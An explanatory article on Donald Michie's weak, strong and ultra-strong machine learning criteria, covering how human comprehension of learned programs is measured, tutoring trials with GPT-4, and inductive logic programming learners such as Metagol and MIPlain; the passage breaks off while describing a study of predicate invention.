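# Ultra-strong machine learning: testing whether a learned program makes people better at a task

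## Michie's three standards for machine learning

Ultra-strong machine learning is a standard for programs that learn from examples. A program meets it when people who study what the program has learned do a task better than people who studied only the examples. Donald Michie, who founded artificial intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, proposed the standard in a 1988 conference paper, "Machine learning in the next five years". It was the most demanding of three standards, and he called the other two weak and strong.

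In machine learning, a program builds a model from examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and applies it to new cases, so nobody has to write the rule for the task by hand. The model may be a few if-then rules, a tree of questions or a very large array of numbers. Researchers usually count how many new cases the model gets right. Michie also wanted to count how many new cases a person gets right after reading the model.

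### Weak, strong and ultra-strong

The trials that came later rest on a restatement of Michie's paper by a group around Stephen Muggleton, who had worked with Michie as a doctoral student. An ultra-strong learner, according to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, must predict more accurately, must put its hypotheses into symbolic form, and must raise human performance once people have studied those hypotheses. The weak criterion keeps only the demand about prediction: the learner does better as it gets more data. The strong criterion adds the demand for symbols, meaning explicit rules or formulas and not a mass of numerical weights. The ultra-strong criterion adds the human reader, who has to outperform someone who studied the training data alone. (Michie's "strong" has nothing to do with the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably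 programmed computer would have a mind.)

Learning the grandparent relation illustrates the three criteria. A learner is given a list of pairs of people, each labelled as grandparent and grandchild or not, along with facts about who is whose father or mother. It meets the weak criterion if it can then label new pairs, with fewer mistakes the longer the list, even if its user learns nothing about what a grandparent is. It meets the strong criterion if it also prints the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. To establish that it meets the ultra-strong criterion, somebody has to give the rule to readers, ask them to label new pairs, and compare their scores with those of other readers who saw only the list.

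Whether a learner passes this test depends on the readers and the examples as well as on the rule, so one learner can pass and another fail with exactly the same rule. With adult readers and ordinary family trees, the grandparent rule would probably fail even though it is perfectly readable, because nearly everyone would spot the relation from the examples alone. If made-up symbols hid the same relation, the rule could pass.

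### Accurate trees that a chess master could not follow

Michie came to the criterion through expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that were supposed to give advice at the level of a specialist. He considered explanation part of the definition. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) wrote that a system that decided well but could not justify its decisions in terms the specialist recognised might be a valuable product but was not an expert system.

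Builders of these systems usually interviewed an expert and wrote down the rules, which went badly because experts could not say what they knew. Michie (1990) illustrated this in *Lighthill 17 years on* with an example from psychology. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes and makes many errors when asked to write the letters onto a blank diagram of the keyboard. Michie's way round this was to collect examples of the expert's decisions and let a program work out the rules.

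The test case that troubled Michie was a chess ending, king and rook against king and knight. In 1978 he asked his students at Stanford to find a way to decide whether the knight's side is lost within two ply, a ply being one move by one player. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, solved the problem with a learning program that became ID3. The program takes examples described by a fixed list of attributes and produces a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. It first builds a tree that is correct for a small working set of examples. It then runs the tree on the other examples, adds the ones it gets wrong to the working set, and builds a new tree from scratch. A hard problem could take 19 or 20 rounds.

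Quinlan then tried a harder version of the problem, deciding whether the side with the knight is lost within three ply. This means that the side with the rook has a move after which it can capture the knight or give checkmate, whatever the reply. Chess masters took up to half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally got it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes by hand and supplied 715 examples, from which ID3 produced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. A search program that Quinlan had spent months writing for the same task was no more accurate than the tree and ran at a fifth of its speed.

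A chess master then looked at the tree and found it "completely opaque", Michie wrote, without even a few glimmers of sense in a large obscure structure. This was one reader's reaction, with no test score to support it. But Michie's laboratory found the same opacity in other chess material, and its industrial associates found it in circuit-board fault finding and process control. Michie thought it was tolerable in some products but alarming in others, such as the control software of nuclear power stations and the American missile-warning system.

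The tree shows why Michie needed a third criterion. A decision tree states every question in symbols, and a patient person could apply it with a pencil, so it technically meets the strong criterion. Large rule sets show the same need. By Michie's account, the largest expert system in the world in 1990 had more than 30,000 rules, and although each may have been clear, nobody was going to learn them all.

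Michie also had a successful example. Researchers at the University of Illinois had built two sets of rules for diagnosing nineteen soybean diseases, one from interviews with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen and the other from a learning program trained on 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time and the machine's more than 99 per cent. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material. Michie concluded that a learned set of rules could be a product in its own right, whether or not anyone ran it on a computer. This is the nearest thing to ultra-strong learning in his writings of the time, but it falls short because the percentages measure only the rules' accuracy. Nobody measured how well Jacobsen himself diagnosed plants before and after reading the machine's rules.

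### The human window

Michie thought the opaque programs were hard to understand because they lay outside what he called the human window. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino connect this idea to the trade-off in chess endings between time (how much a program computes) and space (how much it stores).

A chess program can play an ending perfectly by looking up positions in a table that holds the value of every possible one, which takes an enormous amount of storage and almost no computation. Another program can store little more than the rules and examine a huge tree of continuations before each move. Both play well, but a person can imitate neither, because human memory fills slowly and mental calculation soon breaks down. Programs between these extremes store a modest number of patterns and need only short calculations, so a person could hope to follow them and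 run them in the head. Michie's two practical questions about any learned rule test for the same qualities: does the expert understand it, and can she check it mentally?

Michie's own laboratory had an example of the storage extreme. In December 1988, the year of the three criteria, Michie and Hayes-Michie reported in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* on a table that Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed for the ending of king and queen against king and two bishops. It covered about 121 million positions and took up some 118 megabytes, which was so large at the time that the laboratory had to buy a new disk. The team sent the table's longest win, which ran to 71 moves, to thirteen chess masters and analysts and asked them to describe the play in their own words. Three replied. One compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen while the king, as the shepherd,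 looked on. Another found several manoeuvres but no pattern in their order, and suspected that there was none. He thought the best players could hardly see a tenth of that far ahead, and added, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary."

John Roycroft, a leading scholar of chess endings, had already tried to learn an ending of this kind, two bishops against a knight. He studied it for about three months from books and about fifteen sample lines of best play, then played ten positions against Thompson's table. He won eight and abandoned the other two after 70 and 69 moves. The shortest possible wins added up to 38 per cent of the moves he took. Later he had free use of the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had been unable to master the whole ending but had achieved at least partial mastery. Roycroft's experience illustrates how well a capable, motivated person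 can do working alone with the data, which is the baseline a machine must improve on to meet the ultra-strong criterion. The project's stated aim was software that could master such a domain and also tutor a human expert in it.

The human window is a suggestive but imprecise idea. Quinlan's tree was tiny compared with Thompson's table, and following one branch takes very little calculation, yet the master could not understand it. Understanding a program therefore depends on more than the number of stored items and steps. The arrangement also has to match concepts that the reader has or can form. Michie's remedy in 1985 was to break a large problem into subproblems and learn a small rule for each. WILLARD, a thunderstorm forecaster built this way from about 140 examples, had thirty modules, each with a single decision rule, arranged about four levels deep. It could print a full explanation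 of its reasoning on demand.

### Logic programs and how a machine learns them

ID3 had another limit. It described each case by a fixed list of properties, and a human being had to think of the properties first. Many concepts concern relations between things, and for those a different notation suits better. A logic program is a set of if-then rules about objects and their relations. A person can read it as a series of statements, and a computer can run it. The named properties and relations in it are its predicates. Muggleton and colleagues use a small family program to show what it takes to understand one. The program below works the same way, with other names:

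```
q(A,B) :- r(A,C), r(C,B).
r(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
r(A,B) :- father(A,B).
mother(anna,peter).
father(peter,lucy).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for anyone. The last two lines are facts: Anna is Peter's mother, and Peter is Lucy's father. By the top rule, `q(anna,lucy)` holds if there is some C such that `r(anna,C)` and `r(C,lucy)` both hold. Mothers and fathers both count as `r`, so C can be Peter, and `q(anna,lucy)` holds. Here `r` means parent and `q` means grandparent, and the program would have been easier to understand with those names.

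Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning whose output is a logic program. The researcher supplies background knowledge (here, who is whose father and mother), examples of the target relation and usually some counterexamples. The learner searches for rules that, added to the background knowledge, yield the examples and exclude the counterexamples. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls 1992 work that used ILP to learn how the structure of a family of drug molecules relates to their activity against a bacterial enzyme.

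Muggleton's CIGOL, an early ILP program from Michie's circle, gives a small example of the process. The task was to learn which positions of a white king, a white rook and a black king are illegal with White to move. The user typed in two illegal positions. In one the kings stood on c4 and d5, in the other on c5 and d6, and the rook was on h1 both times. CIGOL first proposed that any position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the rook on h1 is illegal. The user rejected this rule because the kings might be far apart. CIGOL then proposed a narrower rule with an extra condition, a new predicate that nobody had given it. The program labelled the predicate `p39` and had so far defined it only for two pairs of numbers, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. When prompted for a name, the user typed "adjacent".

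Michie and Hayes-Michie held that this dialogue helps keep the final program comprehensible, since a person has approved and named every new concept in it. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it is much weaker than the ultra-strong criterion. The person who typed "adjacent" already understood chess, so the dialogue doesn't test whether a beginner would learn anything from the finished rules.

### Why accuracy won, and why nobody ran the test

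The field settled on a simpler standard than Michie's. In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. Wikipedia's *Machine learning* describes this definition as widely quoted. Riddle (1998) taught it to students in Auckland a year later. Muggleton and colleagues contrast it with Michie's definition, describing it as based on predictive accuracy alone.

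The definition leaves P open, so P could be a score that measures how well people understand the output. In later lecture notes, Riddle (1999) called the choice of P very important and offered human comprehension as one possibility. She also pointed out that the definition is loose enough to include a database that answers queries better because its users have updated it. In practice P nearly always meant accuracy. Anyone can compute accuracy in seconds on examples held back from training, and different laboratories can compare methods on the same file. Measuring comprehension requires human volunteers and an agreed way of questioning them. Statistical methods such as neural networks did very well on accuracy, and producing output that people could read did not raise a learner's score. Mitchell's definition probably reflected the habit of measuring only accuracy more than it caused it.

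ILP researchers already had learners with readable output, but almost thirty years passed before anyone ran a trial of the ultra-strong criterion. A learner passed that trial. The main obstacle had been that "comprehensible" had no agreed measure. Researchers called logic programs comprehensible because they could read them themselves. Muggleton and colleagues eventually based their measure on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. They also mention that Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, made it much easier to recruit people. Early learners were also limited. A convincing trial needs a relation that is hard to see in the examples but short once stated, which often calls for new predicates or rules that refer to themselves, and most early ILP systems handled neither well.

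Michie had come closer to a trial than the long gap suggests. Between 1984 and 1986 his group tried out rule-learning programs as tools for teaching children elementary algebra. Michie and Hayes-Michie call the pilot's results positive, but they give no scores and mention no comparison group. They also planned to test how well teenagers who had never played chess could work out what makes a position illegal from a series of examples. Those teenagers would have supplied one half of the comparison, the group that has only the data.

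### The criterion in 2026

Researchers who run trials with people define the ultra-strong standard more exactly than the early summaries did. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) requires that an explanation "quantifiably improve human out-of-sample performance compared to self-learning", where out-of-sample performance means performance on cases that were not among the examples studied. The paper describes weak learning as improvement without any capability to explain, which differs slightly from the older scheme, where a strong learner also meets the weak criterion. King, who built some of the first robots to plan and carry out their own experiments, values the ultra-strong criterion because it makes explanation an empirical question, and he wants it to be a central aim for machines that do science.

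Textbooks tend to define the criteria more loosely. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, calls them weak, strong and ultrastrong AI, and says of the last only that the system should be able to teach its hypothesis to a human. This omits the comparison with people who study the data on their own, so a system would qualify even if its teaching helped people no more than that study did. The omission doesn't affect Plaat's judgment that most modern machine learning has reached only the weak level, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chooses moves and estimates who is winning, but it doesn't output a hypothesis that people can read. Go players have eagerly studied its games, and Plaat mentions books on the new Go theory that followed, but people worked out that theory themselves, using the program's games as additional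 examples.

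## Saying what must improve, and compared with what

A trial of the ultra-strong criterion measures the difference between two groups' average scores. The hard part is deciding what each group studies, what questions they then answer, and whether they may still look at the material while answering.

### Comprehension and explanatory effect

The comprehension measure is modelled on school reading tests. The comprehension of a program P by a population of people S, written C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S classify new cases after they have studied P briefly and can no longer see it. Someone who can recite the program's rules but can't apply them therefore gets a low score.

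Researchers can put other study material in P's place. Suppose E is a set of labelled examples and M(E) is the program that a learner M produces from them. Unaided comprehension, C(S, E), is the score of people who study only E. Machine-aided comprehension, C(S, M(E)), is the score of people who study M(E). Michie requires the second score to be higher than the first.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, widened the second measurement. Their participants could study an explanation made from the program, in words or pictures, instead of the program's own text. They write the resulting score as C_ex and subtract unaided comprehension from it to get the explanatory effect:

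```
E_ex = C_ex − C(S, E)
```

If the effect is positive, Ai and colleagues call the learned program beneficial to that population, and if it is negative, harmful.

Suppose a machine learner receives twelve strings of coloured beads, six of them marked "lucky", and produces the rule that a string is lucky if the bead after its first black bead matches its last bead. Thirty adults study the twelve strings and their markings for five minutes. Thirty others do the same but also see the rule. The researcher then removes the strings and the rule and asks all sixty people whether each of twenty new strings is lucky, which ten are. The first group averages 12 right out of 20, or 0.60, and the second averages 16, or 0.80, so the explanatory effect is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. If the rule were so long that its readers misapplied it and averaged only 10, no better than guessing, the effect would be 0.50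 − 0.60 = −0.10.

A positive difference is necessary but not enough, because two random groups will rarely have the same average even if the rule is worthless. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* therefore combines it with a statistical test. Suppose individual scores in both bead groups have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the difference is then 0.20 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.05, and the observed effect is almost four times as large. With only five people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.13, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time.

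The 2025 paper's measure also differs from Michie's full scheme in that it puts no limit on the form of the machine's output. A neural network that taught people through pictures could show a positive explanatory effect, but Michie would still have required it to produce explicit symbols.

### Why the conditions are there

The test uses new cases because people could memorise twelve strings of beads without noticing any rule. Trials differ in how new the cases are. Ai and colleagues gave participants fifteen game positions before training and fifteen rotations and reflections of them afterwards. Both groups had seen the earlier positions, so the similarity doesn't favour either, but it makes it harder to judge how well the skill would apply to less similar positions.

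Brief study matters because people can often work out a rule alone if they have long enough. John Roycroft spent three months on his chess ending and partly mastered it. An explanatory effect therefore depends on study time, and the same rule might show a large effect after five minutes and none after a week. If both groups get equal time, the machine-taught group has less time for each example because it also has to read the explanation. This is fair, since anyone who learns from an explanation has to spend time reading it.

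Researchers take the material away before the test because otherwise they would be measuring how well participants follow instructions. With the bead rule on a card in front of them, most adults would get nearly everything right and might remember nothing the next day. But this condition underrates rules that people could keep at hand. A nurse may do excellent work from a forty-line dosing protocol pinned to the wall, yet the protocol would fail Michie's test if nobody could remember it.

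The notation includes the population because the effect depends on who is learning. A rule that helps teenagers who have never played chess may be useless to a master who already knows it, or to a child who can't follow it. The later version of the formula in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* also specifies two separate groups, drawn at random from the same population. Without random assignment, a gap in scores might only mean that the quicker learners ended up in one group.

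Both groups also need the same examples, and ideally the same information about the right answers. During training, Ai and colleagues asked people in both groups to choose between two moves, then told them which was correct. Only the machine-taught group also saw an explanation. If the self-learning group had not seen the correct moves, the difference in scores would have combined the effect of the explanation with the effect of being told the answer.

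Accuracy is the usual score, but the subtraction also works with other scores. Later trials have scored people's sorting by its rank correlation with the correct order, and their choice of diagnostic tests by the information gained.

### Choosing the comparison

The simplest design is to test people, teach them, and test them again. Any improvement could come from the explanation, practice, the examples or getting used to the screen. A second group that goes through the same routine without the explanation shows how much people improve from the other causes alone. One trial of mathematics help, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, had such a group. Participants who received hints from ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, and those who received no help gained 1.85 per cent. The second group's small gain indicates that practice contributed little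 in this case.

A no-help group may see fewer worked examples than the other groups, in which case a gain over it may show only that studying examples is better than not studying them. The ultra-strong comparison is stricter because it uses a self-learning group, which has all the data the machine learned from.

A trial can also compare the machine's explanation with one that a person wrote. The ChatGPT trial also did this, using hints by human tutors. The ChatGPT group gained more in every subject, but not by a statistically significant margin. "Equivalent", the word in the paper's title, is too strong for this result. The trial spread 274 people over three kinds of help and four subjects, about 23 for each combination, so it could have missed a sizeable difference between the two kinds of hint.

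The conclusions we can draw from a human-written explanation depend on what its author was explaining. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* added a third group that read short texts experts had written about the learned program. If such a text helps and the machine's own text doesn't, the program contains something worth teaching, but the automatic wording fails to convey it. A text by a teacher who had never seen the program would instead test whether the machine had found anything that a good textbook lacked. A learned program could easily help people more than self-study but less than the textbook. It would still meet Michie's criterion, but few people would have a reason to use it.

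### Doing better with a tool and doing better without it

Researchers can also leave the machine's advice in view during the test. They then measure how well the person and the machine perform together, but find out very little about what the person has learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured the same students' performance with and without the machine.

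The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem in its underlying idea.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Control classes used their textbooks and notes. Classes in the "GPT Base" group had laptops with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was told to help the student solve the problem. Classes in the "GPT Tutor" group used the same model, but it was given the correct solution and the teachers' list of common student mistakes, and told to give hints but never the full answer. Independent graders marked the work blind.

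The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are adjusted for the students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice, with help available | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control (mean score) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base (difference from control) | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor (difference from control) | +0.361 | −0.004 |

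Relative to the control mean, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent below the control students. Because the control score was low, this was a loss of about five points out of a hundred, and the standard error of 0.022 gives a plausible range of one to ten points. GPT Tutor's estimated effect on exam scores was close to zero, with a standard error of 0.013 that makes a true gain of more than about two points unlikely, so the practice scores alone would have greatly overstated how well it taught.

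Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm: GPT-4's mistakes might have misled the students, or the students might have copied answers without learning the method. They asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its logical errors lowered the students' practice scores sharply but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, where students who had learned a wrong method should have repeated it. The chat records also suggest copying, since the most common message to GPT Base just asked for the answer. Today's models would rarely get such problems wrong, but if copying caused the harm, more accurate answers wouldn't prevent it.

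The trial's exam came at the end of the same session, so it did not measure what students remembered a month later. The control classes had no laptops, so the comparison reflects the effect of the laptops as well as GPT-4's advice. The trial also did not test the ultra-strong criterion, because GPT-4 had not learned a program from the practice problems for students to study. But the exam difference, unlike the practice difference, has the same form as an explanatory effect, so only the exam counts as evidence about teaching.

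Later work on mathematics suggests the same. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that practice built around mastery led more students to get three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. Delayed results were most encouraging when the researchers built AI help into the mastery routine, though those gains were only marginally significant. A June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, compared students before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students did better on unsupervised word problems and worse in supervised exams. Their performance on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but a general decline in mathematical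 skill should have lowered the graphing scores too.

### Ratings, and predicting the machine's answer

Many researchers evaluate explanations without testing whether anyone gets better at the task. They may ask people how good an explanation seems, which is quick but unreliable. The GPT Base students did not think they had learned less than the others, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants gave some of the highest ratings to a composite of several kinds of explanation, yet it did not clearly improve their performance.

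Hase and Bansal measured simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output. They used one neural network that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and another that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In forward simulation, participants studied sixteen cases with the model's answers and then predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same sixteen cases with explanations added and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw one case with the model's answer and predicted how the model would answer a changed version of that case.

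Only two of the five kinds of explanation had a clear effect. LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour near a single case with a few weighted features, raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points. Showing people the most similar case from a stored set raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by between 9 and 10 points. These are before-and-after comparisons, so practice could account for part of the gains. But practice should also have raised scores with the other explanations, and several of those produced almost no change.

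The right answer in a simulatability test is whatever the model says, whereas in a comprehension test it is the truth. If the model calls a glowing review unfavourable, a participant in a simulatability test has to say "unfavourable". Hase and Bansal balanced their cases between the model's successes and its errors so that nobody could do well just by knowing the truth. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a program that identifies birds, notes that a person can name the bird correctly but fail to foresee the program's mistake, or foresee the mistake without knowing the bird.

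If a learned program is wrong on two of twenty new cases, a reader who follows it perfectly scores 20 on simulation and 18 on comprehension. Another reader, who notices the errors and corrects them, might score 18 on simulation and 20 on comprehension. Michie would have preferred the second reader. The two tests are equivalent only when the program is always right, as it can be in a small game with no noise in the data.

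Simulation, in which people predict the model's answer, has been the more popular test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) observes that few studies measure whether explanations help people predict the true answer. It also describes a simulation result in which participants could predict the output of a simple formula for property prices when it used two features, but not when it used eight. This result fits Michie's idea of a human window.

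Researchers disagree about what a good simulation score proves. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) uses simulation to judge how faithfully an explanation represents the underlying model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats simulation as a test of an explanation's usefulness, separate from its faithfulness to the model's inner workings. The second reading is safer, because people can learn to predict a machine's answers from regularities in its behaviour without knowing how it works.

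### An explanation can be useful and untrue

Comprehension scores depend even less on how the machine works. Suppose a network recognises a species of duck by the reeds in the background of the photographs. A second program produces an explanation that mentions the shape of the bill, which really does distinguish the species. People who read it get better at identifying ducks, so the explanatory effect is positive, even though the explanation is false as an account of the network. Anyone who relied on it to decide whether to trust the network with photographs from a zoo, which may have no reeds, would be misled.

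Hase and Bansal report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can directly understand the computations it performs. An explanation added afterwards may only approximate those computations, and may mislead. An exact statement of a procedure can also be incomprehensible, as Quinlan's chess tree was to the chess master.

One reply is that Michie wanted people to learn about the world, not about the machine. Michie and Hayes-Michie said they wanted rules that express "useful knowledge" and that both computers and human brains can interpret. They also reported, without measurements, that rules from their learning programs greatly helped users understand the domain. For a botanist who wants to diagnose soybean diseases, it hardly matters whether a computer reached its diagnoses in the same way. King similarly thinks a machine should communicate its scientific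 discoveries in forms that improve later work.

This reply holds for discovery and teaching, but it doesn't address Michie's worry about opaque software in dangerous work. People supervising the controls of a nuclear power station need to know what the software will do and why, and a helpful but inaccurate account would leave them at risk.

ILP offers a better answer for these cases because the learned program is the model. The computer runs the same rules that a person reads, so the rules describe exactly what it computes. Strictly, this is true only if people read the program itself. Ai and colleagues turned their learned rules into English sentences and pictures "with manual adjustments", and their participants had to rely on that translation. Errors in the translation are at least easy to look for, since someone who can read logic programs can compare a few sentences with a few lines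 of rules and run the program wherever the two seem to disagree.

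## Learning a program that people can read

Comparing a learned program with its English translation is practical only if the program is reasonably short and clear, which depends a good deal on how the learner builds it. The programs in the early ultra-strong trials came from meta-interpretive learning, a form of ILP that Muggleton and his colleagues developed. The researcher supplies examples, primitives and rule templates. The learner fills in the templates and invents new predicates if necessary.

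### Filling in the templates

A template, which specialists call a metarule, is a rule with blanks in place of its predicates. One example is the chain template:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

P, Q and R are the blanks. If the learner puts "grandparent" in P and "mother" in both Q and R, it gets the rule that A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some C and C is the mother of B. In the simpler identity template, P(A,B) holds if Q(A,B) does. The learner can only write rules that fit one of its templates.

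*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the field, shows how a program called Metagol learns what a grandparent is. Metagol starts with facts about who is whose mother and father in a small family. It also gets four examples of grandparents, including Ann and Steve, who are both grandparents of Amelia. The one counterexample is Amy, who is Amelia's mother. Metagol then goes through these steps:

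1. It picks an example, say Ann and Amelia, and tries to prove it from the facts and any rules it already has. It has no rule about grandparents yet, so this fails.
2. It tries the identity template, which would need a known relation that holds directly between Ann and Amelia. There isn't one.
3. It tries the chain template, which needs somebody in between. Ann is Amy's mother and Amy is Amelia's mother, so the proof works with "mother" in both blanks, and Metagol keeps the completed rule.
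4. It moves on to Steve and Amelia. Steve is Amy's father, so the existing rule doesn't cover him, and Metagol has to add another.
5. Once it has proved all the examples, it checks the counterexample. If its rules also make Amy a grandparent of Amelia, it goes back and tries other ways of filling the templates.

The four examples cover every combination of mothers and fathers, so these steps alone would produce four rules. But Metagol searches for the smallest program that works, trying one rule first, then two rules and one new predicate, then three rules and two new predicates, and so on. With three rules it finds the short family program with `q` and `r` again, but calls the two relations `grandparent` and `grandparent_1`. The main rule chains `grandparent_1` twice, and the other two rules make that relation cover both mothers and fathers.

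Metagol invented the predicate `grandparent_1`, which means "parent", and formed its name from the task's name and a number. The invented predicate saves more rules as the chain of parents gets longer. A program for great-grandparents needs eight rules without it and still only three with it.

Some tasks can't be learned without invention. Suppose the task is to find the third letter of a word, and the only template is the chain. The primitives are "head", which takes the first item of a list, and "tail", which removes it. The task takes three steps ("tail", "tail", then "head"), but a chain has only two. Metagol solves this by inventing a predicate that removes the first two letters, then chaining it with "head". The chain template also allows recursion, in which a rule refers to itself. If "ancestor" fills both P and R, and "parent" fills Q, the rule states that A is an ancestor of B if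 A is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of B.

Most early attempts at predicate invention failed. A learner must determine when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it and whether to keep it. Metagol's templates and its preference for small programs settle all three questions, but someone has to choose the templates. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) calls this choice a major open problem, because too few templates may exclude the right program and too many make the search very slow.

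A formula that Ai and colleagues use shows how fast the search grows. With m templates of at most j conditions each, p predicates and n rules, the number of possible programs is at most

```
m^n × p^((1+j)n)
```

With three rules, the grandparent task has two templates with at most two conditions, and five predicates, including the two new ones. This allows at most (2 × 5³)³, or about 15.6 million, programs. Ten templates would raise the limit to nearly 2 billion. Metagol tries only a small part of these, because it builds only rules that help to prove an example. Even so, it has difficulty learning large programs and can't handle wrongly labelled examples. These weaknesses are one reason so much of the evidence on ultra-strong learning comes from games and small invented domains.

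### Two programs for noughts and crosses

The choice of primitives affects readability as much as the templates do. Two related learners, MIGO and MIPlain, produced very different rules for noughts and crosses because one had a primitive that the other lacked.

Muggleton and Hocquette (2019), in *Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning*, introduced MIGO, which uses Metagol to learn from games it plays itself. A game's result doesn't show which moves were responsible for it, so MIGO plays against a perfect opponent, which ensures that MIGO's prospects can't improve during a game. If MIGO wins, the starting position must have been winnable and every move MIGO made must have kept it so, which means all those moves can serve as examples of good play. Each game starts after both sides have made one random move, because a perfect opponent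 would never lose from an empty board.

MIGO learns how to win in one move, adds that rule to its background knowledge, and uses it to learn how to win in two and then in three. For winning, its only primitives are "move", which generates legal moves, and "won", which recognises a finished win. With clearer variable names, its program for winning in two is:

```
win_2(Now,Next) :- win_2_1_1(Now,Next), not(win_2_1_1(Next,Later)).
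win_2_1_1(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), not(win_1(Next,Later)).
```

Now, Next and Later are positions, and each includes whose turn it is. The invented predicate `win_2_1_1` describes a safe move, one after which the other player can't win immediately. The top rule is therefore to make a safe move that leaves the opponent with no safe move.

MIPlain, the learner that Ai and colleagues built, is a variant of MIGO. It also learns from moves that failed to win, and it prefers programs that run efficiently. The most important difference is an extra primitive, "number_of_pairs", which counts a player's pairs on the board. A pair is two marks of the same player in a line whose third square is empty. With the same variable names, MIPlain's program for winning in two is:

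```
win_2(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), win_2_1(Next).
win_2_1(Next) :- number_of_pairs(Next,x,2), number_of_pairs(Next,o,0).
```

In English, X should make a move that gives X two pairs and leaves O with none. O can block only one of the pairs, and X completes the other.

Consider this position, with X to move:

```
X . O
. O .
. . X
```

If X takes the bottom left corner, the left column and the bottom row each contain two Xs and an empty square. O had a pair on the diagonal from top right to bottom left, but X's new mark blocks it. X now has two pairs and O has none, so the move satisfies MIPlain's rule, and a player can check this by looking at the board once.

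MIGO's rule leads to the same move, but the player must look ahead to apply it. The player must check that none of O's four possible replies wins, then find a winning answer to each. If O takes the middle of the left column, X wins in the middle of the bottom row, and vice versa. If O plays elsewhere, X can win in either of those two squares. Ai and colleagues count this difference as a reduction in the mental work of running the program, and they later used MIPlain's rules in a trial.

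This position would be a poor test question. X has to block O's diagonal or lose on the next move, so someone who only knew to block threats would find the right move without having learned anything about making two pairs.

MIPlain's rule for winning in three also uses pairs. X makes one pair, O has to block it, and X must then be able to win in two. The player still has to look ahead, but only along one line of play, because O's reply is forced.

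MIPlain's developers defined "number_of_pairs" and gave it to the learner, so some of the credit for the readable rule belongs to them. MIGO learned its own definition of a safe move, but no reader would recognise the name it generated. The extra primitive also makes MIPlain's rules less general. MIGO's rules for winning in one and two moves also apply to Hexapawn, a small game in which each side tries to get a pawn across the board, but counting pairs would be no use there. Muggleton and Hocquette found that learning either game first helped MIGO to learn a larger or harder one.

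Muggleton and Hocquette describe MIGO's rules as relatively easy to comprehend, and their paper's title calls the strategies comprehensible. But they did not test the rules on readers and left that to later work.

### Short programs and meaningful names

Judging by the grandparent program, invented predicates should help readers because they make programs shorter. But they may not help much if their names are meaningless, as with MIGO's safe move. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested both ideas in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*. Their participants, tested in April 2016, were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one course in Prolog, the main language for logic programs. The researchers analysed results from 78 of the 87 participants, leaving out three who had not finished and six who had answered "don't know"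 to more than half of the questions.

Each student saw a family tree, a list of facts and a program for a relation called simply `p`. There were four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The researchers varied three things, with two options for each:

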